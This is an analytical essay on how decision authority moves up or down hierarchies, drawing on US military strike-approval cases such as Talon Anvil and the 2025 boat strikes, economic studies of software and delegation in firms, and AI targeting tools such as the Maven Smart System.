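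Supporters of the 2025 change argued mainly that it would save time. According to Ceder, military leaders had complained that White House involvement made them too slow to hit targets that might soon move. Officials told The War Zone that delegated authority had allowed a quick attack on a ship carrying weapons to Somali militants (*Rapid Strike On Smuggling Ship Off Africa Highlights Increased Authorities*). But a senior defense official conceded to CBS News that the new process raised the risk of bad decisions and civilian deaths.

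Neither the 2017 nor the 2022 rules covered self-defense strikes, which regional commands could usually authorize without White House approval. This may be one reason Just Security's *What the White House Use of Force Policy Means for the War* predicted that the 2022 rules would change little about how the U.S. military operated in Somalia.

### The war on Islamic State

Iraq and Syria had separate rules. In late 2015, Central Command began to delegate approval of strikes there that put civilians at risk. The task force commander could approve them, and officers below him could approve the less risky ones. Colonel Warren told Military Times that this happened gradually, by type of target. For example, once headquarters had seen enough strikes on oil trucks, it might stop asking to see them.

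Central Command was therefore delegating the cases it knew best. The change fits Garicano's model, in which subordinates handle common problems and refer rare ones upward. A general gains little by personally approving the hundredth strike on an oil truck. The change fits less well with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's reasoning, by which these cases should be the easiest to centralize because they recur and leave good records.

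The Cipher Brief reports that in December 2016 Central Command let the new task force commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, delegate the approvals that the rules still reserved for him, and that he did so. He also let some advisers with Iraqi units call in air strikes without going through a strike cell, the operations room that normally handles them.

CFJC Today's *US changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017) shows what this meant in practice. An Iraqi general whose troops were under mortar fire near Mosul called his American adviser on a simple Nokia phone. The adviser used another phone to ask a nearby coalition base to find the mortar from the air and destroy it. A few months earlier, the request would probably have gone through a command center much farther away. Phone technology had not changed since then, but Iraqi troops had been stuck in heavy fighting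 for weeks, and commanders were under pressure to finish the battle quickly.

### Talon Anvil

Delegation went furthest in a secret strike cell called Talon Anvil, which *The New York Times* revealed in 2021. From 2014 to 2019, about 20 people, mostly from the Army's Delta Force, worked there in shifts, first in Iraq and later in Syria. They picked targets from the video of up to a dozen drones. The cell launched 80 or 90 percent of the strikes, according to an estimate by Dave Philipps, one of the *Times* reporters, in Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*.

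Townsend's policy of delegation let the highest-ranking enlisted soldier on duty order air strikes. This was often a sergeant first class, several ranks below the most junior officer, according to *NYT*, Quay's summary of the newspaper's findings. For offensive strikes, the cell could still need approval from a commander, who might refuse or tell it to wait. Philipps says the cell avoided this by calling most of its strikes self-defense. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that officials told the *Times* some of the targets were far from any fighting.

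The self-defense claims led to more delegation than the rules were meant to allow. Whether a strike needed a senior commander's approval depended on how the cell described it, so the cell could partly choose the level of approval it needed.

Drone crews in Nevada, analysts in California and an operations center in Qatar all had access to video of what the cell was doing. Some pilots refused to drop bombs, and analysts phoned the cell to argue, sometimes about whether the people on the screen were fighters or children. But the cell usually made the final decision. Officials said that its members sometimes turned the drone cameras away at the moment of a strike so that investigators would have no video.

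Philipps describes a strike on the Syrian village of Karama in March 2017. Before dawn, the cell told the drone crew that it wanted to use up all the aircraft's weapons. It picked a building that it believed was an Islamic State command center, although the drone detected no movement and no enemy radios or phones. Others on the team wanted to wait and watch. The cell ordered a 500-pound bomb, and women and children stumbled out of the smoke. The team counted and reported more than two dozen people dead or badly hurt. When the *Times* later asked about the strike, Central Command denied that it had happened.

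Two years later, officers in Qatar were watching video of a crowd sheltering by a river near the town of Baghuz when an American jet bombed it. They had to find out who had ordered the attack. About 80 people died. The military identified 16 of them as fighters and four as civilians, and did not classify the other 60 or so.

Several current and former special operations commanders denied that carelessness was widespread. Townsend blamed civilian deaths on "the misfortunes of war", pointed out that he had ordered the monthly casualty reports made public, and said outside groups had not investigated rigorously. Huntley, who had worked in a strike cell, warned against treating a large number of self-defense strikes as suspicious in itself. Islamic State had few marked bases or vehicles, and Americans working alongside local troops were often in danger.

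Much of the case against Talon Anvil comes from four anonymous officials who dealt with it on hundreds of strikes. Pilots' refusals and analysts' objections suggest that others shared their concerns. But the unit's records are secret, so outsiders cannot check how typical the worst strikes were. Some people also told Philipps that a slower, more careful campaign might have left more Syrians under Islamic State for longer.

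Inexperience may have been a bigger problem than low rank. Delta Force trains soldiers for raids, not for running an air campaign, and members of the cell typically stayed for about three months. Philipps heard that bad strikes sometimes came in clusters when a new team arrived. A colonel equally new to the work might have made many of the same mistakes.

### The Kabul strike

In August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul hit the car of an aid worker arriving home and killed ten members of one family. American officials had said that the strike destroyed a car full of bombs, according to a *Times* article republished by Harvard Kennedy School.

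A drone's video usually goes to a team of analysts and operators, often far from the aircraft (Lewis and Vavrichek, *Rethinking the Drone War*, 2016). In principle, any of them can spot a mistake. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), a law article co-written by the journalist Azmat Khan, explains why this didn't happen in Kabul. People watching the car saw someone load a package gently, saw the car stop at a Taliban checkpoint, and saw a gate open and shut behind it. They took each as evidence of a planned attack.

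An extra watcher helps only if they might see the scene differently. If everyone has heard that the car belongs to a bomber, a carefully handled package will look like a bomb to all of them. The article describes similar reasoning before a 2015 strike in Mosul that killed four civilians. Analysts thought that men opening a gate for cars suggested an Islamic State facility. They saw no weapons, but explained this by saying that Islamic State fighters hid theirs, so neither seeing weapons nor seeing none could have changed their minds.

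Talon Anvil's watchers had the opposite problem. Many of them did see things differently, but they couldn't make the cell stop.

### A strike approved by the Secretary of Defense

Seven months after giving commanders in Africa more freedom, Hegseth kept the authority to approve strikes in another campaign for himself. On September 2, 2025, American forces attacked a boat that the administration said was smuggling drugs for a Venezuelan gang. Hegseth was the target engagement authority, according to ChinaTalk. According to *The Troubling Defense of the Second Strike* (Anderson and Orpett, 2025), this was the first of 22 strikes on alleged smuggling boats that had killed at least 87 people by early December.

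The first missile left two survivors on the wreckage. About 41 minutes later, Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, ordered a second strike that killed them. *The Washington Post* reported that Hegseth had earlier given a spoken order to "kill everybody". Bradley and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told members of Congress that Hegseth had given no such order. Hegseth and the White House said the second strike was Bradley's decision.

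McIntosh says Hegseth stopped watching after the first strike. As target engagement authority, Hegseth could have approved a second attack in advance, and McIntosh argues that he would then share responsibility for it whether or not he was watching. If the administration's account is right, formal authority for the operation was at the very top, but an admiral made its most disputed decision.

Bradley reportedly said that the wreck might still have held cocaine and that the survivors could have been rescued and gone back to smuggling. The laws of war protect shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting. Anderson and Orpett reply that the boat no longer worked, that the men apparently had no radio, and that Bradley's reasoning would remove this protection from almost anyone who might be rescued. They also doubt that the campaign as a whole is lawful.

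The commanders had 41 minutes, far longer than many dynamic strikes allow, so haste can't explain the decision. Another drawback of approval at the top, according to McIntosh, is that nobody in the department could review the strike impartially after the Secretary approved it, and the questions went to Congress. The Secretary could have reviewed it impartially if Bradley had been the target engagement authority.

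The administration moved strike approval to a lower level for one campaign in February and kept it at the top for another in September, although the drones and communications were much the same. What commanders could see does not easily explain the difference.

### Did lower approval lead to more civilian deaths?

Larry Lewis, who co-wrote *Rethinking the Drone War* and studied civilian casualties for the Pentagon, found that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria rose every year that Talon Anvil operated and was about ten times the rate for similar operations in Afghanistan.

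As approval moved down in those years, the fighting also reached large cities and the bombing became more intense. RAND mainly blamed civilian casualties in the 2017 battle for Raqqa on conditions on the ground and poor intelligence, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don’t do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). With few Americans there, the coalition relied heavily on air power and Kurdish troops, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022). After Central Command delegated approval of riskier strikes in the fall of 2015, pilots dropped a record number of bombs in November, i360Gov reported. More bombs can kill more civilians even if each strike is as careful as before, and heavy fighting can be the reason commanders delegate approval.

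The mix of targets can also bias a comparison between commanders. In an invented example, 2 percent of deliberate strikes and 10 percent of dynamic ones kill a civilian, whoever approves them. A general approves 80 deliberate strikes and 20 dynamic ones, while a captain approves 20 deliberate and 80 dynamic. Civilians die in 3.6 percent of the general's strikes and 8.4 percent of the captain's, although the captain is no less careful. The bias can instead make senior commanders look worse, because the rules sent them the strikes with the highest expected civilian harm.

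The death counts are unreliable too. The military counted about 1,400 civilian deaths in the campaign, while Philipps cites an outside estimate of about 7,000. *“Mistakes” in War* draws on more than 1,300 of the military's assessments, the most comprehensive records available. Of the cases where the military accepted that it had probably harmed civilians, it attributed 4 percent to mistaking civilians for fighters. *Times* reporters who visited a sample of strike sites found that such mistakes were a major factor in 17 percent of incidents. Units often assessed their own strikes, according to Philipps, so a change in who approved strikes could also change how many deaths the military recorded.

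It would be fairer to compare strikes on one type of target before and after commanders delegated the authority to approve them. Strikes on oil trucks might be a suitable case, if the military released records of who approved each one and investigators independently checked the casualties.

High-level approval has its own problems. In June 2015, before the main delegations of approval authority, coalition aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. American planners expected no civilian deaths, but the explosives inside blew up and the strike may have killed as many as 70 people. The U.S. Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that staff had spent hours reworking the plan to get the estimate of civilian harm low enough for the strike to go ahead. He called this "standard practice in this conflict".

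Estimates of the harm expected from a strike rely partly on computer modeling. Warren explained that the level of approval depended on the expected harm. A specialist who lowers the estimate can therefore also lower the rank of the officer who has to approve the strike.

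## What analytics has done to delegation in companies

Delegation is easier to study in companies than in the military, where most records of who approved which strike are secret and outsiders can seldom count how often decisions moved between levels of command. Economists have asked thousands of factories the same questions about delegation, and one American retailer spent a year ignoring its buyers' decisions in randomly chosen stores to measure the effect on profits.

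### Planning software and data networks

Bloom and colleagues theorized that easier learning moves decisions down the hierarchy and easier communication moves them up. They tested this on about 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In the summer of 2006, interviewers who didn't know how well each firm was doing phoned plant managers and scored their answers, without the managers knowing about the scoring.

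Bloom and colleagues measured plant managers' autonomy by combining their answers to four questions. The managers said how much they could invest without asking head office, and who really decided on hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, launching a new product, and sales and marketing. Interviewers scored the last three answers from 1 (head office decides everything) to 5 (the plant manager does). They also asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work, and which of them divided up the tasks.

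Separate data from a market research company showed which technologies each firm had. Planning software puts a company's stocks, orders, machine failures and finances into one database. If a fire closes a filter supplier, the manager of an exhaust factory can look up which orders are at risk, reschedule production and find another supplier without calling anyone. Design and manufacturing software similarly helps production workers solve problems. Data networks between sites make it easier to ask someone higher up.

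| Technology | Whose autonomy | Difference linked to the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Plant manager's | 0.19 standard deviations more |
| Data network | Plant manager's | 0.19 standard deviations less |
| Design software | Workers' | 10 percentage points more likely that workers mostly set pace and tasks |
| Data network | Workers' | 4 percentage points less likely, but not statistically significant |

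These effects are modest. If autonomy follows a bell curve, an increase of 0.19 standard deviations would put an average plant manager ahead of about 58 percent of the others. The result for design software is large relative to the roughly 8 percent of firms where workers mostly set the pace and tasks, but it rests on the few companies, about 3 percent of the sample, that used the software.

On these figures, a company that installed both planning software and a data network would see almost no change in its plant managers' autonomy. That may explain why older research on "computers" and centralization found contradictory results. Bloom and colleagues also found that the number of computers per employee had no clear effect.

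### Distance from Walldorf

The causation could run the other way, because companies that already trust their plant managers might be more willing to buy them good software. To check, Bloom and colleagues needed something that affected whether a firm had the software but had no other connection to delegation, which economists call an instrument.

The software company SAP began in Walldorf, a small German town. New technology tends to spread outward from its birthplace, and firms farther from Walldorf were less likely to have planning software. They also delegated less. Distance predicted which firms used SAP's own product but not which used its rivals', and it didn't predict a firm's size or the education of its staff. This makes it less likely that some other difference between firms near Walldorf and those farther away explains the pattern.

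For data networks, the instrument was the price of leased lines, which varied between countries because some had opened their telephone markets to competition sooner. If networks centralize decisions, industries that rely heavily on them should delegate more in countries where lines are expensive, such as Poland, than in countries where they are cheap, such as Sweden. Bloom and colleagues found this pattern too.

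But the estimates that use these instruments are suspiciously large. In them, planning software raises a plant manager's autonomy by 1.9 standard deviations, ten times the simple estimate, and data networks lower it by 2.8. The software would give an average plant manager more autonomy than about 97 percent of the others, which is hard to believe. The Walldorf estimate uses only 161 firms, and the network estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. The instruments are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

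Data networks reduced delegation, which counts against the rival explanation that these technologies mattered mainly because they helped plants coordinate with one another without head office. If that were right, both technologies should have increased delegation.

Planning software also seems to inform top management, not only the people lower down. In a separate survey of 431 German and Polish firms, IT managers tended to agree that it gave top management better information (an average of 3.8 out of 5). They were less convinced that it sped up messages from the top to employees (2.8). The 0.19 is therefore what remained after any centralizing effect.

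### Predictive analytics in American factories

Labro, Lang and Omartian (2023), in *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority*, found the opposite for predictive analytics, a newer technology that uses past data to forecast things like demand, defects and staffing needs. They compared more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants using confidential census data from 2010 and 2015.

*Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor*, from the Kenan Institute, reports that plants that used more predictive analytics had less authority of their own. The researchers measured delegation by the plant's say over hiring, promotions, pay, advertising, prices, new products and capital spending. With predictive analytics, head office could forecast demand and adjust prices and the product mix without relying on local expertise. It could also predict how many people a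 plant needed and so take over more of the hiring. Plants also spent less on managers' pay.

Head office also decided what data the plants gathered, according to an earlier version of the study, *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*. If head office doesn't collect figures on, say, how often a local customer changes an order, a plant manager who has already lost some approvals will also find it harder to argue that the forecast is wrong.

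As companies took authority away from plant managers, they tied the managers' bonuses, promotions and dismissals more closely to targets. A plant manager could therefore be more likely to lose the job over a missed target while having less say over the prices and staff that helped determine the result. The researchers had expected companies to weaken the bonuses, since there is little point in rewarding people for results they no longer control. One defense of the closer link is that the targets also became more accurate, so meeting them may have depended less on luck.

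The plants became more efficient, with lower inventories and larger shipments. But a better forecast reduces unsold stock no matter who acts on it, so centralizing decisions may not have caused the improvement.

### Why the findings differ

Planning software and predictive analytics give new information to different people. The manager of the exhaust factory already knew the factory and learned from planning software how many filters the company's other plants had. Head office already knew the company's overall position, and predictive analytics helped it forecast what customers near one plant would buy the next month. In both cases, decisions moved toward the people who had learned the most.

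This also fits Dessein's model, in which a better forecast can lead a superior to take back authority over a decision. It may therefore be useful to ask who will gain new information from any new system.

The studies may also disagree because of timing. Bloom and colleagues measured software between 2000 and 2006, when storing and sending data cost more. By 2015, a head office could use far more detail from each plant. The samples also differ in country and firm size, so some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with the software.

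*HR-Analytics* (Lehmann, 2026), a survey of nearly 500 Swiss companies, supports the idea that the type of technology matters. It covered software that analyzes employee data to work out, for example, why people resign or how many staff a shift needs. Companies that used this software delegated more. Strategic decisions moved from top managers to middle managers, and employees without a managerial role made more of the operational decisions. The largest changes were in planning work, defining tasks and investing.

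Lehmann compared companies that were similar in size, industry, strategy, culture and general level of technology. The software ranged from simple dashboards to systems that use machine learning to manage people. A dashboard that shift leaders can read works much like planning software, while a system that assigns the shifts leaves them with less to decide. For companies that want to strengthen their employees, Lehmann recommends sharing the data with them quickly and not fully automating decisions. The results were first published in December 2024, so they provide little evidence about the AI agents companies use now.

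None of this settles what caused what. A head office that wants more control may buy predictive analytics to get it, as Pinsonneault and Kraemer argued about earlier computers. Labro and colleagues checked their results using growth in the government's demand for data, and the results held. A plant that has to collect more figures for regulators has a reason to adopt analytics that doesn't depend on how much control head office wants. But regulation might also lead head offices to supervise plants more closely, in which case this check would make analytics look more centralizing than it is.

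The study by Bloom and colleagues has a different problem because it relies on plant managers' descriptions of their own autonomy. A manager with a rich new database may feel more in charge without being so. The question about investment is less open to this error because managers answer it with a sum of money.

### Computers in trucks

George Baker and Thomas Hubbard's 2004 study of American trucking examined on-board computers, which recorded how drivers drove but did little forecasting. According to Bloom and colleagues, the computers made it cheaper to monitor how much care drivers took, and this led to more vertical integration, with weaker incentives for drivers and less delegation.

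A driver who owns a truck has a good reason to look after it, so a company that can't see how its drivers behave benefits from letting them own their trucks. Once a computer records speeding, the company can own the truck and supervise the driver instead. Truck ownership doesn't determine who chooses the route, so the study measures delegation only indirectly.

The economist Canice Prendergast distinguished between measuring results and measuring behavior. If a trucking company gets better at measuring results, such as whether the load arrived on time and undamaged, it can pay for results and let the driver decide how to achieve them. If it gets better at measuring behavior, such as speed and braking, it can give detailed instructions and enforce them. Live drone video mostly helps a general measure behavior. The general can see what a captain is doing, but often needs weeks to find out whether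 a raid weakened the enemy.

The factories don't fit Prendergast's argument neatly. Labro and colleagues found that companies measured results better and tied more pay to them, but still delegated less. The argument seems to depend on the plant manager knowing something that head office doesn't, and predictive analytics had reduced that advantage.

### Overruling a hiring test

A company that takes decisions away from its managers loses whatever they knew that wasn't in the software's data, but it also gets rid of their mistakes and favoritism. Researchers can measure which effect matters more by checking what happens when people overrule an algorithm.

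*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that hired for the same kind of simple service job, similar to data entry or call center work. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, although the companies had paid to train them. The companies gradually introduced an online test that graded applicants green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the grades but could still hire whomever they preferred.

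Across nearly 266,000 hires, the test lengthened the average stay by just over 25 percent. The researchers then looked at exceptions, in which a recruiter hired an applicant with a lower grade over one with a higher grade. Recruiters made about 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made.

Recruiters who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. Among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6 percent shorter. The test's benefit was also much smaller where exceptions were more common. With the test, stays became just over 25 percent longer at a location with an average exception rate, but only about 9 percent longer at one with a rate one standard deviation above average.

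Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the yellows these recruiters chose were better than the greens they passed over, perhaps because that month's applicants were weak. They followed passed-over applicants who got the job in a later month. Greens who had lost out to a red stayed about 14 percent longer than that red, and yellows who had lost out to a red stayed about 12 percent longer. The gap between greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was only 4 percent and might be due to chance. In the quarter of hires for which the companies shared output per hour, the exceptions did not seem to work faster either.

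The study records hires but not job offers, so a recruiter whose green applicants all declined looks the same as one who ignored them. The finding held in cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it was less likely that all of them had declined. Recruiters also chose how often to overrule the test. A company that forced them to follow it might get a different result, for instance if good recruiters resigned.

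Recruiters in these companies generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to discover that their hunches were wrong. The jobs were also simple and done individually, and a questionnaire could predict fairly well who would suit them. Hoffman and colleagues think a manager's own impressions may be worth more for complex work.

They also mention a middle course, in which a company lets recruiters make a limited number of exceptions. The limit forces recruiters to save their exceptions for the applicants they feel surest about. Head office sets the rule, while recruiters still decide individual cases.

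### Overruling a stock algorithm

A car parts retailer has to guess which of tens of thousands of products will sell in each store. Customers with a broken car won't wait for an order, and a typical part sells about once a year. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes one retailer's algorithm, which used local car registrations, the weather and past sales to flag products for removal from a store's shelves. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of the proposed removals.

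To find out whether the buyers were right, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a 12-month trial with the retailer, covering more than 30,000 products. Some stores followed the buyers' decisions, while others, chosen at random, followed the algorithm's recommendations instead. Because the choice was random, the trial provides much stronger evidence about cause than any of the surveys.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* found that the buyers' decisions reduced profitability by 5.77 percent, but raised it by more than 23 percent for products new to the market. The algorithm had little sales history to learn from for these products. The buyers had friends at the suppliers, who see which parts are failing well before an independent retailer does. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts from a dealer, who orders them from the manufacturer.

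The buyers worked for the head office and chose stock for stores all over the United States, while store staff took no part in the experiment. The experiment therefore compares human judgment with an algorithm at the same level of the company, and doesn't show that local knowledge beat central data. It also supports Goldfarb's point that some of a company's unwritten knowledge is held at headquarters.

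Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole also studied a car parts retailer, and the figures they report in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reflect worse on managers than their conclusions do. In the product category they examined, managers overrode the software's recommendation in 48 percent of decisions, and in 38 percent of all decisions they probably shouldn't have, so about four in five overrides were probably mistakes. Managers made the right decision 53 percent of the time, while always following the software would have been right about 80 percent of the time. This comparison treats every decision as equally valuable, but a manager who spots one part that sells very well may make up for several errors.

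Choi and colleagues stress that managers improved on the software when a product was new or its demand was volatile. But they found that the odds of an override were only 10 percent higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one. Starting from 48 percent, that raises the chance of an override to about 50 percent. The managers knew where their judgment was useful, yet overrode the software nearly as often in other cases.

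The managers also gave in to pressure from the independent owners of some stores. According to the managers, these owners were more careful with cash and saw the software as a ploy to sell them more stock. When managers overrode the software for these stores, 37 percent of the changes were reductions, compared with 7 percent for stores the company owned. Many of the parts they removed would probably have sold. The managers may have known these stores well, but they used their discretion to please the owners.

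### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

Kesavan and Kushwaha's later work suggests that the step at which people intervene matters. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let buyers at a spare parts chain change the sales forecasts used by an inventory algorithm. The algorithm then calculated stock levels from the new forecasts. Profitability was 4.92 percent higher on average than with no human involvement.

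A buyer who hears from a supplier that a brake sensor keeps failing can raise its forecast, and the algorithm will work out which stores should carry it. If buyers have to overrule the algorithm's final decisions instead, they must do so store by store and may get the arithmetic wrong even with good information. This is probably part of why adjusting the forecast gave the better result. But the two experiments involved different tasks, so the change from a loss to a gain can't all be due to the step at which buyers intervened.

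Only 521 of the 17,476 products in Kesavan and colleagues' later experiment (3 percent) were in the growth stage. Unless those few products earned a very large share of the profits, the gain also can't have come only from new products, and the buyers must have known something useful about older ones too.

Just 24 buyers handled all these products. If the company had gone back to letting the staff at each store choose its stock, it would have gained whatever they knew, but none of these experiments measured that gain.

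Evidence on pricing also favors central data, but the methods are weaker. In a pilot at the clothing chain Zara, managers who followed an algorithm's advice on clearance prices raised revenue by almost 6 percent, IESE Insight reports, but managers who choose to follow advice may be better managers in other ways. Columbia Business School's *dealing data* describes a company whose salespeople could adjust the list price for each market. Researchers estimated that central prices, finely tuned to each market, could have raised profits by up to 27 percent over what the company earned, but nobody tried those prices.

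### Generative AI and the missing managers

Studies of generative AI at work have mostly measured how much people produce or how they feel about it. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on technology and work design. Only 14 dealt directly with who has authority to decide, while 87 dealt with workers' well-being and other psychological effects.

The productivity results bear on delegation. At a customer support center, an AI assistant raised productivity by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent among novices, partly by passing on what experienced colleagues knew. By Garicano's reasoning, workers who can learn answers this easily should refer fewer problems upward. But a company could also respond by hiring less skilled people and leaving its managers' approval rules unchanged, and output per worker would look much the same.

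Espinal Maya argues that companies get more from AI when the workers who use it can act on its advice or reject it. In the paper's illustration, two factories have identical AI, and the one that sends the recommendations to machine operators does better than the one that sends them to supervisors. The paper's data don't test the argument closely, because they come from a survey of 6,799 Colombian manufacturers in 2019 and 2020, before generative AI was in wide use, and they use the general quality of management as a stand-in for the design of work.

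In August 2026 FM magazine reported on a global survey in which regular users of AI felt more self-sufficient, while AI was replacing some of the informal conversations from which people learn. This offers only a hint about delegation, because people can feel self-sufficient without having permission to decide. If employees talk to one another less, they may also lose the kind of gossip that helped the car parts buyers beat their algorithm on new products.

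Many forecasts concern middle managers. Fair Observer's *The Impact of Automation on Corporate Decision-Making* (2024) describes "the flattening", in which technology companies cut large numbers of middle managers. It also covers a theoretical model by Mustafa Dogan, Alexandre Jacquillat and Pinar Yildirim that challenges the common belief that automation gives lower managers more power. The model shows only what could happen under its assumptions. The job cuts have an obvious alternative cause, since the same companies had hired middle managers very quickly during the pandemic.

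Even if AI clearly reduced the number of managers, that wouldn't show whether decisions had moved up or down the hierarchy. In Bloom and colleagues' sample, plant managers whose firms had design software directly supervised about 28 percent more people, and the workers had more freedom. In the plants Labro and colleagues studied, spending on managers fell while head office took over their decisions. Data networks reduced plant managers' autonomy without measurably changing how many people they supervised.

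A company could test how generative AI affects its own delegation by giving an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of its plants. A year later, it could ask Bloom and colleagues' questions at all the plants and compare the largest purchases that plant managers in the two groups had approved alone. The test would cost little compared with the software.

### From stores to armies

Some military work closely resembles what these companies do. An army has to decide which truck parts to keep at which depot and recruit thousands of people for fairly standard jobs. The evidence suggests that in such decisions the central software's choice should usually stand, with some way for people to add what they know about new equipment.

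Decisions about whom to attack differ from hiring decisions, partly because armies find out so little about the results. A recruiter's mistakes show up within months, but a commander may never get a reliable count of the dead after ordering a strike, or learn who was in the building after refusing one.

Even if an army recorded the outcome of every override perfectly, it would collect data slowly. Suppose a commander overrides the software twice a month and is right 60 percent of the time. The army would need about 190 overrides to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing this record from a coin toss at the usual 5 percent significance level. That would take eight years. By then, the commander would have moved on and the software would have changed many times. Buyers who reject more than half of an algorithm's recommendations for tens of thousands of products can produce 190 overrides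 very quickly.

Companies can use feedback on the results of overriding the software to limit discretion to the people and products for which it has improved results. An army without this feedback can't tell which of its officers override the software well. It may then rely on rank or reputation, or forbid overrides altogether.

The other large difference is that an enemy adapts, whereas customers don't try to defeat a retailer's forecast. An enemy who learns what the software looks for will stop doing it, or will do it somewhere harmless as a decoy. Each new tactic is like a new product with no sales history. Only 3 percent of the products in Kesavan and colleagues' later experiment were new in this sense. In a war against a capable opponent, the share of important decisions with no useful history could be far higher.

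Labro and colleagues' results may be the hardest to apply to combat because companies used predictive analytics most in stable industries, where last year's data are a good guide to this year. The head offices that took control therefore did so in conditions that favored central control.

The buyers in the car parts experiment did well with new products because they talked to suppliers. In a war, the person with equivalent contacts might be a captain who talks with village elders, or an intelligence officer at headquarters who hears from an allied government. The experiment therefore doesn't show that armies should leave unfamiliar cases to the captain.

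Armies could copy the experiment's design in exercises. Officers would decide when to overrule the software, and the organizers would follow the officers' decisions in randomly chosen engagements and the software's advice in the rest. Another team of officers would play the enemy and could try to deceive the software. A few hundred simulated engagements would take weeks instead of years. However, officers may overrule a machine more readily when nobody can die.

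## Where AI systems have moved decisions in current wars

The evidence on how AI systems change command in war is weaker than the evidence from companies, because armies don't assign the systems to units at random. Most of it comes from officials, suppliers and analysts who describe what the systems can do. But armies with very different command traditions now use similar tools. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) groups the American Maven Smart System with Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments, because they all sort intelligence from many sources to support military decisions, usually about targets. If software alone determined who decides, decisions should have moved the same way in every army that adopted it.

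### From sensor to strike in Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. One product is the Maven Smart System, a map-based program that runs on software from the data company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it can take a user from raw sensor data to an ordered strike:

1. The system collects drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents. U.S. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
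2. Computer vision models pick out possible targets, which appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen.
3. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
4. The user selects a target, and an algorithm ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The software sends the request to the chain of command for approval, as Probasco describes in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024).
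6. The user orders the strike from the same screen, watches the result and records the damage.

In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, commanders could ask an AI system for lists of particular kinds of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. The system could produce new lists within minutes of processing damage reports, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

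Staff officers used to do this work with eight or nine separate systems, moving detections from one to another by hand. Army artillery staffs also lacked easy access to satellite images. They now have it, so part of the information step has moved down to them.

A military can change who sees information without changing who has the right to approve a strike. Probasco writes that Maven can show users different screens depending on their role and clearance. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe decision support systems that let users design the workflow, with steps that run in parallel or strictly one after another. A headquarters using such a system could change the workflow to require a colonel's approval for every strike, or to remove that requirement.

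### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed much of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the American targeting cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell, which many consider the most efficient in U.S. military history, had more than 2,000 staff, while the corps used about 20.

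The corps did this in exercises, from simulations to live fire at practice targets, while the earlier cell worked in a real war. The figure of 20 also leaves out the people who worked on the software. At least 21 companies helped develop it, and when soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse in changing weather, they worked with the developers to improve it. Some of the work of the 2,000 has therefore moved to engineers outside the chain of command.

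Within one headquarters, a smaller staff concentrates decisions, because choosing which of a thousand vehicles to examine more closely is part of targeting, and far fewer people now do it. But 2,000 people could also staff 100 cells of 20. With the software, an army could delegate targeting by putting a cell in every brigade, or centralize it by keeping a single cell at corps headquarters and cutting the brigades' staffs.

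Army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to reject a target. A commander who made them all alone would have 3.6 seconds for each. Twenty people who split them evenly would have 72 seconds for each. If each decision took five minutes, the unit would need about 83 people deciding at once, or rules that settled most cases in advance.

Faster targeting also shifts control to whoever supplies the ammunition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units using such tools will run out of shells quickly unless resupply speeds up too. A brigade that is allowed to choose its own targets still can't hit them if the division above it sends the shells elsewhere. They propose using AI for resupply, but find that much of the data this needs sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Putting that data online would help the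 brigade get shells, and would also let the division see exactly how many the brigade had left.

The other proposal, to make the planning cycle for air missions much shorter, could give lower units more influence. Planning and coordinating American air missions normally takes 72 hours, so a captain has little reason to request an aircraft for a target that will be gone in an hour. With a shorter cycle, the request might be worth making, though a higher headquarters would still assign the aircraft.

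Small headquarters are also harder to attack. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* says this matters because China plans to disrupt American command with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes. But even a small headquarters can control its units closely. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) expects commanders and their staffs to spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it. A general could use the time saved to think about the campaign or to supervise captains more closely.

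### Wider access

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (CSIS; Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The U.S. Army has been developing a standard eight-hour course because units are getting the system so quickly.

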